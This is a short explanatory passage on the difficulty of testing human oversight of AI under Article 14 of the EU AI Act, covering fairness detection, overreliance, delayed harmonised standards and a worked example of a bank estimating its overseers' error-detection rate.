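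Some requirements are hard to test either way. To count how many unfair decisions an overseer catches, a tester needs to know which decisions are unfair, and people use definitions of fairness that can't all be satisfied at once. Awareness of overreliance is also hard to test, because an overseer may explain the danger correctly and still approve whatever the system produces.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines the effectiveness of oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. This depends on more than what overseers understand, so a comprehension test would cover only part of it.

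Official technical standards could eventually define what counts as enough. A system that conforms to them would be legally presumed to meet the corresponding requirements. However, European standards bodies have missed two deadlines, and by October 2026 they had published only one of the standards for high-risk systems, on quality management. Suppose a bank plants 200 errors and its overseers find 170 of them. The bank can estimate their detection rate at roughly 80% to 90% if the errors are independent, but neither Article 14 nor any published standard specifies whether that is high enough.
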